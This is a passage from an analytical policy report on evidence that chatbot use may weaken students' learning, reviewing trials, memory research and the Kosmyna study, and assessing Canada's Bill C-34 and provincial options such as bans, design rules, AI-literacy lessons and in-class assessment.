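None of these trials took place in Canada, but that probably matters less than differences in the conditions of chatbot use. Algebra is much the same in Istanbul and Ontario, and students everywhere can copy an answer.

In the first Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff were in the room and the laptops could not open other websites, so students who got only hints from GPT Tutor could not look up the answer elsewhere. A teenager at home who gets a hint can paste the problem into another chatbot and get the solution in seconds. GPT Tutor's near-zero effect is therefore close to a best case for such tools at home, unless the student wants to work through the problem without being given the answer. Most teenagers have a chatbot that is more like GPT Base.

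Home use could be worse than GPT Base in one respect, because students at home can finish early, as those in the Chinese study tended to do once they used AI, whereas students in the trial stayed for the whole session. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which used records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS, found that students spent less time on problems, and learned less from them, once generative AI was available. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study did not assign students at random, and the education think tank FutureEd cautions that it does not settle how much harm AI does.

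On the other hand, the trials may overstate the harm to the average Canadian student. GPT Base students had the chatbot open for every practice problem, while many Canadian students use one only now and then. Some ask it to explain things they would otherwise have given up on, as a student without a tutor or an educated parent might. The chatbot errors that misled some students in 2023 are also much rarer now.

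The timescales are also very different. The Turkish students took each exam minutes after practising, on material from the same session, whereas PISA tests what students have built up over years. The similarity between the Turkish loss of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 20 PISA points, and the 28-point gap for drafting therefore means little. Small losses could accumulate if students never return to the material, or disappear if they revise it properly before exams.

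A trial of ordinary home use would be possible but difficult. Researchers cannot take ChatGPT away from half the teenagers in Canada, most of whom already use a chatbot for schoolwork. But they could randomly offer some families or schools a programme that discourages students from drafting with one, and then compare unaided test scores. Suppose the programme reduced the share of students who draft with a chatbot weekly from 24% to 14%, and stopping raised a student's score by 20 points. The average score in the group offered the programme would rise by only 2 points. Researchers would need nearly 40,000 students in each group to detect that reliably, or about half as many if earlier test scores explained half of the variation in students' scores. For comparison, Canada's whole PISA sample was about 24,600 students.

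## How handing work to a chatbot could weaken learning

If chatbots lower test scores, they most likely do so because students let them do the recalling, organising or checking that an assignment calls for, so less of the material enters the students' long-term memory. The chatbot's text reads smoothly, and students come away believing they have understood it. Then they sit a test without the chatbot and can't answer the questions. Psychologists had good evidence for parts of this sequence long before ChatGPT, mostly from adults, but nobody seems to have traced all of it in the same group of teenagers.

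### Cognitive offloading

People often offload mental work, for example when they write a shopping list. *Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task.

Handing work over can also leave people remembering less. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia facts into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the facts remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. Later experiments also found that handing off mental work helps at the time but weakens memory afterwards, according to *The impact of AI on note taking in higher education*, a blog post by Genio, which sells note-taking software.

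Forgetting a fact that a computer has saved is sensible if the computer is there when the fact is needed, but students in an exam can't look it up. Students also hand over more than storage to a chatbot, because it can supply a finished argument, while a student who looks up a saved fact still has to work out how to use it.

Some offloading does not matter for learning. Dubé has no objection to students using AI to organise notes or format materials, because that leaves more time for thinking about the content, but counts paraphrasing and brainstorming as part of the thinking. Which tasks matter depends on what the assignment is for. For example, using a spelling checker hardly reduces what a student learns from a chemistry report, but greatly reduces what they learn from a spelling exercise.

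### Practice by recall

Recalling something from memory makes it easier to remember later. Francis Bacon and William James had already described students testing themselves while studying, according to a review by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), whose own experiments made the idea widely known. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), they asked 120 undergraduates to read short science texts about the Sun and sea otters. Each student read one text twice, for seven minutes each time. They read the other once, then spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember, without feedback.

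On the final test, they recalled these shares of each text:

| Time until the final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led to better recall after five minutes but worse recall later. In a second experiment with 180 students, one group studied a text in four sessions, while another studied it once and then recalled it three times. A week later, the first group remembered 40% and the second 61%, although the first had read the text about 14 times and the second three or four times.

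The second result, which people usually quote, overstates the benefit of recall. Each recall session lasted ten minutes and each reading session five, so the recall group worked for 35 minutes in total and the rereaders for 20. Both methods took the same time in the first experiment, so its difference of 14 percentage points is the fairer estimate.

Neither experiment involved a chatbot or a teenager. Butler and Roediger tested something closer to a chatbot's summary in *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*. Their participants watched three lectures and, after each one, either studied a ready-made summary, took a multiple-choice test or wrote short answers. A month later, they remembered most from the lecture on which they had written short answers. Studying the summary was still better than doing nothing, so a student who reads a chatbot's summary carefully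 will probably learn something from it, but less than by answering questions.

### Misjudged understanding

Students often don't know when they need to study more, so they might not make up for lost practice. In the second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke asked students how well they expected to remember the text in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rereaders gave the highest average answer, 4.8, but later remembered the least. Those who had recalled the text three times gave an average of 4.0 and remembered the most.

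It is easy to mistake familiarity for knowledge, because a text feels familiar by the fourth reading. Trying to recall it is unpleasant but shows what the reader hasn't learned. Checking oneself straight after reading doesn't help much, because the rereaders were ahead at five minutes.

Students may be especially likely to misjudge how well they understand a chatbot's explanation, because it is fluent and tailored to their question. The Turkish students who practised with GPT-4 were overconfident, which fits this. But Klopukh (2026), whose master's thesis compared rereading with ChatGPT-generated study guides, notes that researchers have rarely tested how such materials affect students' judgement of their own understanding.

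Misjudgement also can't explain every case. A student who submits a chatbot's essay unread presumably knows they have learned nothing. The students at risk of overestimating how much they have learned are those who read the chatbot's explanation and want to understand it.

### One homework task done three ways

Suppose a science teacher asks students to summarize a two-page text on why Canada is warmer in July than in January. The text explains that the Earth's axis is tilted. In July the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes Canada at a steeper angle and for more hours each day.

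A student working alone has to decide what matters, connect the Earth's tilt to the angle of the light and that angle to the temperature, and put this into words. If the explanation stops making sense partway through, they have to go back to the text. A student who asks a chatbot for a summary has all this done for them in seconds. A third student uses a chatbot that only asks questions, such as "What would change if the axis were not tilted?" *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for argumentative essays, which comments by asking questions and will not write or rewrite any text.

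| Mental step | Student alone | Chatbot writes the summary | Chatbot only asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole text | Yes | Optional | Yes, if the questions require it |
| Choosing the main points | Student | Chatbot | Student |
| Recalling without looking | Only if the student puts the text away | No | If the student answers before looking back |
| Connecting the ideas | Student | Chatbot | Student, with prompting |
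| Noticing mistakes | Student, who may miss some | Only if the student compares the summary with the text | Student, with prompting |

Students might later have to explain on a test why Canada is cold in early January, even though the Earth is closest to the Sun then. A student who worked out how the angle of sunlight affects warmth has a good chance of answering, but one who remembers only a bullet point saying that tilt causes the seasons may well get stuck.

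Working alone does not guarantee learning. Many students summarise a text by copying sentences from it, and they would do better with good questions from a chatbot. Those questions might not help either if students give one-word answers or get their answers from another chatbot.

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues use a ranking by the psychologist Michelene Chi that helps to sort these cases. Reading without doing anything else is passive. Selecting or paraphrasing is active, and producing new ideas or explanations is constructive. Interactive learning, in which both partners in a conversation contribute something of substance, ranks highest. In Chi's terms, a student who types one request and reads the reply is closer to listening to a lecture than to having a conversation.

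### What laboratory studies have found

The best-known study of offloading to ChatGPT, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), measured brain activity. The researchers assigned each of 54 people to use ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools in three essay-writing sessions. They recorded brain waves with electrodes on the scalp and calculated connectivity, a measure of how far signals from different parts of the brain vary together. Connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in those using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

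In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brain connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands. The researchers called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 39, not teenagers, from universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes for each essay. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team calls the study preliminary and lists the small number of participants and the single type of task among its limits.

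Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise more serious problems in their comment on the study. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but the study's 54 participants fall far short of it. Some comparisons of essay topics used only two to four essays per group. The study's paper also makes contradictory statements about which group quoted more accurately after the switch. Lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or weaker motivation rather than less thinking.

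Participants' difficulty quoting their essays is more persuasive evidence than their brain waves, though it is not surprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, which counts against the idea that every kind of help weakens learning. Before the fourth session, the ChatGPT users had spent about an hour writing with it over several months. They may simply have been less used to doing the task alone.

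The Canadian Teachers' Federation cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in its policy brief as evidence that dependence on AI can lead to a decline in critical thinking and creativity. The researchers did not test for either decline, and their study can't support a claim about schoolchildren.

Other experiments are less famous and mostly just as small. They point in different directions:

- Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and less deep thinking. Georgiou relied on their own ratings and did not test what they had learned.
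- In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), people who studied with a chatbot retained less than those who used books, but they understood and connected the main concepts about as well. The difference in retention had shrunk two weeks later.
- *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports an experiment with 50 undergraduates. Two weeks after practising, those who had used AI scored 6.50 on an unaided essay and the others 6.23. With so few students, the margin of error leaves room for a loss of about 18%, so the result is reassuring only up to a point.

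Research with adolescents is newer. In the English trial of note-taking, the participants were 14 and 15, and taking notes also helped them draw inferences from the text. But Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the text. They assumed that almost any activity would beat passive reading. The trial therefore can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than just reading a history text once, as many teenagers would otherwise do.

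Records of real schoolwork provide some evidence on the last step, the unaided test. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their own offloading, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years, probably the ALEKS study. After the drop in study time, students did worse on supervised questions about the same material. The records fit the sequence well, but they do not directly measure what students did with the time or how much they thought they knew.

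### Dubé on chatbots as products

Dubé accepts the argument about lost practice but puts much of the blame on the companies that make chatbots. Dubé's two main claims are about the text chatbots produce and why companies design them as they do.

Dubé worries that short bullet points leave out context and so mislead even students who sincerely want to understand, according to Head Topics' summary. This is plausible, but every summary leaves things out, including those in textbooks, and a student can ask a chatbot for more detail. According to GovTech's *OECD*, a US team found in a 2025 experiment that people who learn about a topic from AI risk shallower knowledge than those who search the web, even when the core facts are the same. This suggests that omission may not be the main problem, in which case longer answers would not help much. The web searchers also had to compare pages and put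 the facts together.

In the March essay, Dubé makes a broader claim about design, arguing that researchers discuss AI "tools" as if they were separate from the products that companies sell, and that no company gains by making its product less engaging. Dubé gives the example of a chatbot that shows how likely each of its sentences is to be true, which learners might stop using once they saw how much they had to check. Dubé also objects to friendly, human-like language that encourages one-sided emotional attachment, and compares chatbots to social media, where companies built endless scrolling to hold users' attention.

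An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) argues that chatbots which remove all friction and flatter their users discourage productive struggle. According to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), a report by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, calls for children's AI to be less flattering and more "antagonistic" to prompt them to reflect.

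The comparison with social media is only partly convincing. Endless scrolling takes up time, whereas homework chatbots appeal to students because they save it. The Chinese students who took up AI finished their homework sooner. A company may still profit if students come back every evening, but the harm to learning would then come more from convenience, which students want, than from a trick to hold their attention. Dubé is more convincing about defaults. A chatbot can either tutor students or write their essays, and ordinary products leave that choice to a tired teenager. Even Maryland's instructors rarely switched on the guided mode.

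### Schleicher on productive struggle

Andreas Schleicher stresses the "productive" mental struggle in the OECD's comparison of learning with sport (Peoples Gazette, *Students who don’t use AI for schoolwork getting good grades than peers*, 2026). Schleicher wants students to use AI as a "scaffold, not a crutch", because technology helps them when it supports that struggle and holds them back when it cuts the struggle short.

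Jacobs, in *You don't get fit by watching sport*, quotes a blunter version: "If learning is easy, it's not learning." This is an overstatement, because people learn a good deal without trying, and difficulty alone teaches nothing. The undergraduates in the recall experiments could write down about 70% of the text at the first attempt, so the task was mostly within their ability. A 15-year-old who doesn't know half the words in a physics text may struggle all evening and learn very little. Schleicher's argument depends on the struggle being "productive", and it is hard to predict which struggles will be productive for which student.

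Schleicher and Dubé agree that students have to do the thinking themselves, but differ on how far students can be expected to do so with the chatbots they have. Schleicher's remedy, as the OECD presents it, includes teaching young people to interpret and assess what AI produces. Dubé is sceptical of making users responsible for a product's flaws and asks, "Shouldn't we be demanding better products not better users?" An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving some students better instruction, others a better default chatbot, and a third group both.

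### How a chatbot could add mental effort

A chatbot can also lead a student to think more, in several ways that Kreijkes and colleagues describe. When it explains a difficult word or sentence, it reduces the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, which can free the student to think about how the ideas fit together. Asking a good question that goes beyond the text is constructive work. A student who answers the chatbot's reply with their own idea or objection is learning interactively in Chi's sense.

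Practice questions are probably the best use of a chatbot, because they give students the kind of recall practice that worked in Roediger and Karpicke's 2006 study. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) cites a system called ChatPRCS that generates reading comprehension questions. ChatPRCS increased readers' mental load and improved their comprehension. A chatbot can also mark answers immediately, which Roediger and Karpicke did not do. Many students have no parent or tutor who could do the same in the evening.

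The weakness of this case is that it describes what students could do with a chatbot, while Maryland's undergraduates rarely asked for practice or feedback. Younger students may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to show more restraint.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they don't expect harm in quite the same places.

| Explanation | Most harmful use | Least harmful or helpful use |
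|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | Having the chatbot summarise or draft | Looking up a detail, answering practice questions |
| Misjudged understanding | Reading explanations without testing oneself | Explaining the material back without help |
| Dubé's account of design | Using an ordinary commercial chatbot alone | Using a tool that independent researchers have tested |
| Added effort | Letting the chatbot finish the task | Getting unstuck, feedback on one's own attempt |

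PISA's larger score gaps for summarising and drafting fit the idea that students lose practice when a chatbot does the work, though weaker students may be more likely to choose those uses. The small gap for "to help me learn" is harder to interpret because the question groups keen students who read many explanations with students who ask for practice problems. The gap could be small because overestimating their own understanding does students no great harm, or because gains in one group offset losses in the other.

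If chatbots weaken learning by reducing practice, the damage should also depend on how much work a student hands over. Suppose students remember a quarter less of each text they give to a chatbot, which is roughly the difference between remembering 42% and 56% after a week. A student who handed over one text in five would then remember 5% less overall, and one who handed over two texts a year would lose almost nothing. This is only an illustration, because the quarter comes from a comparison of rereading with recall. It also leaves out any loss of skill in summarising, which might build up more slowly and last longer than the loss of a few facts.

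An experiment on the summarising task could test many of these predictions. Researchers would randomly assign teenagers to write the summary alone, get it from a chatbot or answer a chatbot's questions. They would ask the students how much they expected to remember, then test them without help a week later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 400 students for each version, making the total almost three times the size of the English sample. Small features of the design could matter too. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two laboratory experiments on learning with a chatbot that were identical except that participants in one could copy and paste. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison with teenagers over a whole school term, which is about the minimum needed to see whether a skill weakens, and not just the memory of one text.

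## What Canada could do, and which proposals the evidence supports

Canadian governments will have to set rules for students' chatbot use before anyone has run such a term-long experiment. The federal government can regulate the companies that make chatbots, and Parliament is considering a bill that would do so, but the provinces run the schools. The evidence is stronger for having students write in class, and for choosing school chatbots that researchers have tested, than for banning chatbots for teenagers.

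### What Dubé asks governments to do

Dubé's article of autumn 2026 calls on governments to regulate chatbots without delay. In the March essay, Dubé had asked for rules on AI education products now, instead of after 20 years, as with social media. The June article on age-specific risks contains the most detailed demands. In it, Dubé objects that current regulations treat young people as a single group, and proposes different aims for each age:

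| Age | What generative AI should do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 3 | Help caregivers notice and respond to a child | Replacing the caregiver's response |
| 3 to 6 | Serve as a tool while an adult guides the child | Seeming to be an authority or a friend |
| 6 to 12 | Support learning and social development | Less mental effort and less contact with people |
| 12 to 18 | Help build independence, identity and judgement | Reliance on the chatbot and weaker judgement |

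Dubé also wants rules to depend on the AI's purpose. Tools in schools should build skills instead of replacing them, and AI tutors should not leave students to plan their own lessons. Reference material should be accurate, link to sources that students can check, and draw on Canadian content. Independent researchers should test AI products and show that they help learning before students get them.

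These demands draw on two reports that Dubé helped write as a scientific adviser, so the reports are not independent support for them. The article discloses funding from three Canadian research funders and none from a chatbot company.

It makes sense to treat a six-year-old differently from a 16-year-old, but nearly all the evidence on chatbots and learning comes from students aged 12 or older, so the demands concerning younger children rest mostly on general ideas about child development. The demand for testing has better support, because the trials showed that two chatbots built on the same model can affect learning differently.

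### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbot companies

The culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill does deal with AI chatbots, although Dubé wrote at the start of the autumn article in L'Express that neither it nor the American settlement with Meta does.

Bill C-34 gives "regulated chatbot services" their own legal category and duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also describes separate rules for chatbots, and Dubé's own June article says that the act would regulate them. However, the bill's name mentions only social media, and the full title in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) doesn't mention chatbots either. Dubé's later sentence may be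 a loose way of saying that the bill ignores chatbots' effect on learning, the subject Dubé turns to next.

Under the bill, chatbot companies would have to:

- reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, such as material that bullies a child or incites violence;
- interrupt a conversation when a user talks of suicide, self-harm or seriously hurting someone, and direct the user to a service where a person is available;
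- reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional attachment, or encourages self-harm or violence;
- build in design features that protect children, which later regulations would specify;
- publish a digital safety plan that assesses the service's risks and explains what the company is doing about them.

A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would enforce these duties. It would have three to five full-time members and could fine a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Courts could impose larger fines for the most serious offences.

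The bill's best-known measure, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, does not apply to chatbots. *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026) reports Miller's explanation that chatbots can do children great damage but also have a role in education and in the government's AI strategy.

### Whether the bill reaches harm to learning

As introduced, the bill would still allow a chatbot to write a student's history essay on request. The seven kinds of harmful content and the harmful behaviours it names include encouraging violence, manipulating people and posing as a human, but none of them concerns learning.

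Two provisions could change that. The government could add harmful behaviours by regulation, and the child-protection design features are still undefined. A regulator might, for example, require chatbots to offer hints before answers on minors' accounts. It is uncertain whether the law would allow a rule aimed at learning, because the law's purpose is online safety, and the provinces are responsible for education.

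Such a rule would also take time. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34*, the Commission would have to publish each draft regulation for public comment and, for child-protection features, consult bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner. DLA Piper expects that the whole act could take years to come into force, even if Parliament passes it quickly.

Parliament is still considering the bill. On 19 November 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee heard from witnesses including Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House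 and the Senate. The government has a majority in the House, so it can decide which amendments pass there.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has proposed an amendment that comes close to Dubé's concerns. She wants the bill to state that safety plans must deal with addictive design. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants more action on chatbots that flatter their users, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Either change might make chatbots less habit-forming, but students could still use them to write essays.

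A less prominent part of the bill could do more to show how chatbots affect learning. The Commission could accredit independent researchers to obtain data from companies for research related to the act's purposes. If that research could cover education, researchers could study what students ask chatbots to do instead of relying on answers to a questionnaire.

### Provincial schools and the federal AI strategy

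Canada's constitution gives the provinces authority over education. The federal government can regulate chatbot companies and pay for training, but it cannot tell schools how to mark essays. What a student may do with a chatbot therefore depends on the province, the school board and often the teacher.

Manitoba has proposed the strictest limit. In April 2026, Premier Wab Kinew announced a ban on chatbots for under-16s, the first such move by a province, according to the business news site The Logic. Kinew cited the risk to mental health and accepted that chatbots may have educational benefits, so the plan doesn't rest on test scores. It concerns access to chatbots in general, not only in class.

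Alberta teachers have taken a narrower position, objecting to chatbots that simulate care for students. *Should AI Chatbots Simulate Care for Students?* (Sabbaghan, 2026) distinguishes this objection from a call for a total ban. Prince Edward Island's schools are still adapting to AI. In a September interview with CBC News about those schools, Dubé advised starting from what is already known about good teaching, according to the TLC Lab's *Dr. Dubé Speaks with CBC about AI in P.E.I Classrooms* (2026).

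Mohammed Estaiteyeh, who studies technology in education at Brock University in Ontario, thinks the policies and support in Canadian schools are often insufficient. In *Canada needs a national AI literacy strategy to help students navigate AI*, he cites a study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries in AI training and literacy.

The federal government's AI for All strategy, announced in 2026, offers free online courses in using AI, training for schoolteachers, and paid internships. It would also make chatbots available to all post-secondary students. The offer to schools is small. Policy Options reports that the government has committed to giving "AI learning kits" to 3,000 of the country's 420,000 public educators, or one in 140.

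The strategy mainly aims to get more Canadians to use AI, but the trials found that the effect on learning depends on how students use a chatbot. Giving every university student a chatbot without changing their courses would be more like the Maryland trial, where few students used the assistant and grades did not improve, than the trial in which instructors designed their own tools.

### Four options and the evidence behind them

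The options for reducing harm to learning differ in who can act as well as in how much evidence supports them.

| Option | Who would have to act | Main finding behind it | Strength of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits by age or grade | Schools and provinces; possibly Parliament for use at home | Heavy users score lower in PISA, and exam scores fell after students in a Chinese county took up AI | PISA shows only an association; the Chinese study is stronger, but neither tested a ban |
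| Rules on product design | Parliament for public products; provinces and school boards for what schools buy | A chatbot that gave answers lowered exam scores in Turkey, while one that gave hints did not | A randomised trial, but in one school with supervised sessions |
| Lessons in judging AI output | Provinces and schools | Daily users who had such lessons scored higher in PISA | Weak, with no average link after adjustment for background |
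| Assessment in class | Provinces, schools and teachers | Recalling material strengthens memory, and homework may not reflect what students can do alone | Strong for recall among adults; no trial of the policy itself |

### Limits by age or grade

New York City has banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students, according to Digital Trends' *Students who use AI every day may be falling behind*. Middle school there normally ends at grade 8, when students are about 14, so the ban does not cover the age group that PISA tested. Manitoba's proposed age limit of 16 would cover most of that group.

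The main reason to limit chatbots in the early grades is caution. Children who are still learning to read and write stand to lose the most basic skills, and schools lose little by going without chatbots. But PISA results can't show that a ban for ten-year-olds would raise their scores. For teenagers, a ban would also stop uses that may help, such as asking for an explanation or practice questions.

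Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a ban for children but supports regulating chatbots. *Government Has a Choice* (Geist, 2026) argues that "AI chatbot" is hard to define because companies have built the same models into search engines, office software and phones. A student who can't open ChatGPT may still have AI in their writing software. Research Money's *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?* describes a growing group of researchers and civil liberties advocates who think bans could harm the children they are meant to protect. OpenAI also objects, saying that teenagers without access would be less prepared for the future. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, though it could still be right.

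Enforcement at home is the biggest practical problem. Australia banned social media for under-16s in December 2025, yet studies found 80% of minors were still using it months later, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settlement opens new front in global fight over social media harm* (2026). Chatbots would probably be harder to block, for the reasons Geist gives. China has shut down AI apps during national exams, as Estaiteyeh notes, but shutting off a service to everyone for a few days is much easier than blocking only teenagers all year.

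An estimated 24% of students draft with chatbots weekly, as discussed earlier. If a Canadian ban led a fifth of them to stop, and each student who stopped gained 20 points, the national average would rise by about 1 point (0.2 × 0.24 × 20). The gain for those students would be large, but the other four-fifths would still draft with chatbots every week.

A ban at home would also require age checks. MediaPolicy.ca expects the proposed social media limit to require photo identification or a face scan from anyone who appears close to 16. A school that blocks chatbots on its own devices does not need these checks, because it knows which grade its students are in.

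Bans could widen gaps between students too. A teenager with a private tutor or an educated parent would lose little, whereas a classmate without that help may lose the only source of explanations in the evening. If only schools enforce the ban, students with good devices and paid subscriptions can keep using chatbots at home. That widens the gap in learning only if they use chatbots in ways that help them learn. If they mostly have chatbots write their essays, they could fall behind instead.

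Leaving access to AI tools to the market is also risky. Winthrop, of the Brookings Institution, warns in the GBH article that free tools are often the least accurate and that richer schools can pay for better ones. Another article in Policy Options proposes that school boards buy vetted tools together so that all students can use them. Joint buying would help with cost and accuracy, but it wouldn't stop students from having the tools do their work for them.

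### Rules on product design

Dubé would rather improve chatbots than train people to use them, and many others support this option. The Canadian Teachers' Federation points to Australia, where chatbot providers must assess the risk of harm to children or face civil penalties. In a McGill consultation with 100 people aged 17 to 23, several described offloading mental work to chatbots in ways they found hard to reverse. In their report, the participants call for rules against addictive design, according to Global News' *Young Canadians want AI companies to make chatbots less addictive*. The group is too small to show how common the problem is, but it shows that some young users want limits themselves.

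Companies can change their products' default settings. As part of its American settlement, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day on its apps for under-18s. Chatbot companies could similarly make a tutoring mode the default on teenagers' accounts.

GPT Tutor's results in Turkey support such a default. But students at home can switch to another chatbot, so a rule would have to cover every popular one. Even then, a teenager could use an adult's account or a model that runs on their own computer.

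A company would also have to recognise homework, which is difficult because a request such as "write 500 words on the causes of the First World War" could come from a student, a museum or a retired reader. Geist warns that making companies monitor what people type would lead to surveillance of conversations that users expect to be private. If the default applied to every minor's account, companies would not need to identify homework, but they would again face the problem of checking ages.

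The Canadian Constitution Foundation opposes Bill C-34 on free-speech grounds. Dehaas (2026), in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained*, argues that the bill would censor chatbots' answers on sensitive topics. This objection is weaker against a tutoring default, which changes how a chatbot helps with an assignment, not which opinions it may express. It would be stronger if the rule also prevented adults or older teenagers from getting a direct answer.

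Rules for school purchases avoid most of these difficulties. A province could require evidence, from tests taken unaided, that students learn at least as much with a chatbot as without it. A large school board would have enough students to test this in a randomised trial.

Dubé's standard is stricter because it requires proof that a product aids learning. GPT Tutor would have failed it, since it largely avoided harm but produced no gain. Provinces would have to decide whether to accept a tool that avoids harm without improving learning, perhaps because it saves teachers time or helps students with disabilities. They would also need to repeat the tests, since companies replace their models within months. Buying a version that stays fixed for the school year would make the results more useful.

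### Lessons in judging AI output

Schleicher and the OECD favour lessons in judging AI output. Estaiteyeh calls for a national strategy on AI literacy, and the federal strategy also relies on training. Tech Policy Press' *Canada’s AI strategy must address the technology’s use in K-12 education* argues that schools need to prepare because AI, unlike smartphones, offers students benefits as well as risks.

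The evidence that such lessons raise scores is weak. Digital Trends wrote that science scores "climb 13 points" when teachers regularly ask students to critique AI answers, but that figure is the gap in PISA between two groups of daily users, and family background may explain part of it.

Dubé doubts that students will keep checking chatbots' work. A more basic problem is that a student who finds every mistake in a chatbot's essay gets useful practice at finding mistakes but none at planning and writing an essay. As chatbots make fewer errors, students will find less to correct and still get no practice at planning and writing.

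Lessons on how to study with a chatbot look more promising, because such advice improved learning in the Chilean trial. Canadian schools could teach students to attempt a problem first, ask for a hint and then explain the answer without looking at it. The Chilean students were at university, so provinces should test the lessons with teenagers before expecting the same gain. Still, the lessons cost little, require no ban and can reach students who use chatbots only at home.

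### Assessment in class

New South Wales, in Australia, has turned to assessment in class. When students write under supervision, the teacher can see what they can do without a chatbot. Canadian teachers report a growing gap between homework and classwork, which is a good reason to do the same, even if classwork hasn't become worse. In China, homework scores rose while exam scores fell, so a teacher who looked only at homework would have thought the students were improving.

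However, fairer marks do not guarantee more learning. Students in both the Chinese county and the Turkish school knew exams were coming, and many still had AI do their work.

Practice in class is more likely to help than supervised exams alone. If students write a first draft by hand, or recall a text from memory before discussing it, they do the work that a chatbot would otherwise do for them. Roediger and Karpicke's experiments support the use of recall, though they tested undergraduates over a week. No trial described here compared schools that moved writing into class with schools that left it as homework.

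The main drawback of writing essays in class is the time it takes. A secondary school credit in Ontario takes 110 hours, and four essays a year at two and a half hours each would use 10 of them, or 9% of the course. Some of that time would come from lessons that students need, and an essay written in two and a half hours can't replace a long research project. For longer projects, teachers could collect notes and drafts in class or ask students to explain their argument aloud.

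Teachers would need help with this. The second Policy Options article warns that telling them to innovate without support is "a recipe for burnout". It calls for federal funding for pilot projects and training, and proposes shared collections of assignments designed with AI in mind, which would spare each teacher from redesigning a course alone.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Many people who want quick action compare chatbots with social media. Travers-Hayward (2026) argues in *Let's Not Wait for Court Cases to Address Cognitive Harms in Education* that governments let a generation of children become addicted to harmful platforms before courts held the companies to account. She wants governments to regulate AI in schools before it does lasting harm to learning.

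The comparison does not show that chatbots are harmful, but the point about delay is sound. A student who is 15 now will have left school before a long study ends. If chatbots do weaken writing, a firm conclusion will come too late to restore that student's lost years of practice.

Acting too early has costs as well, and a rough calculation can help to compare them. Suppose there is an even chance that weekly drafting lowers a student's score by 20 points and an even chance that it does nothing. A measure that persuades one student in ten to stop would then have this expected effect on the average score:

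0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 point

At 20 points a year, that is one twentieth of a school year, or nearly two weeks of school. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a change in homework or a few lessons on study habits could be worth trying before there is proof. A measure that took a month of teaching from every student would need stronger evidence, unless it had other benefits.

Provinces can also test the measures as they introduce them. Few could train every teacher or supply a new tool to every school at once, so some schools will have to wait. If a province chose the first schools by lottery and gave every school, including those still waiting, the same unaided test at the end of the year, it would have a randomised trial of its own policy. With enough schools, it could compare extra in-class writing, a tested tutor and ordinary teaching before deciding what to extend to the rest.
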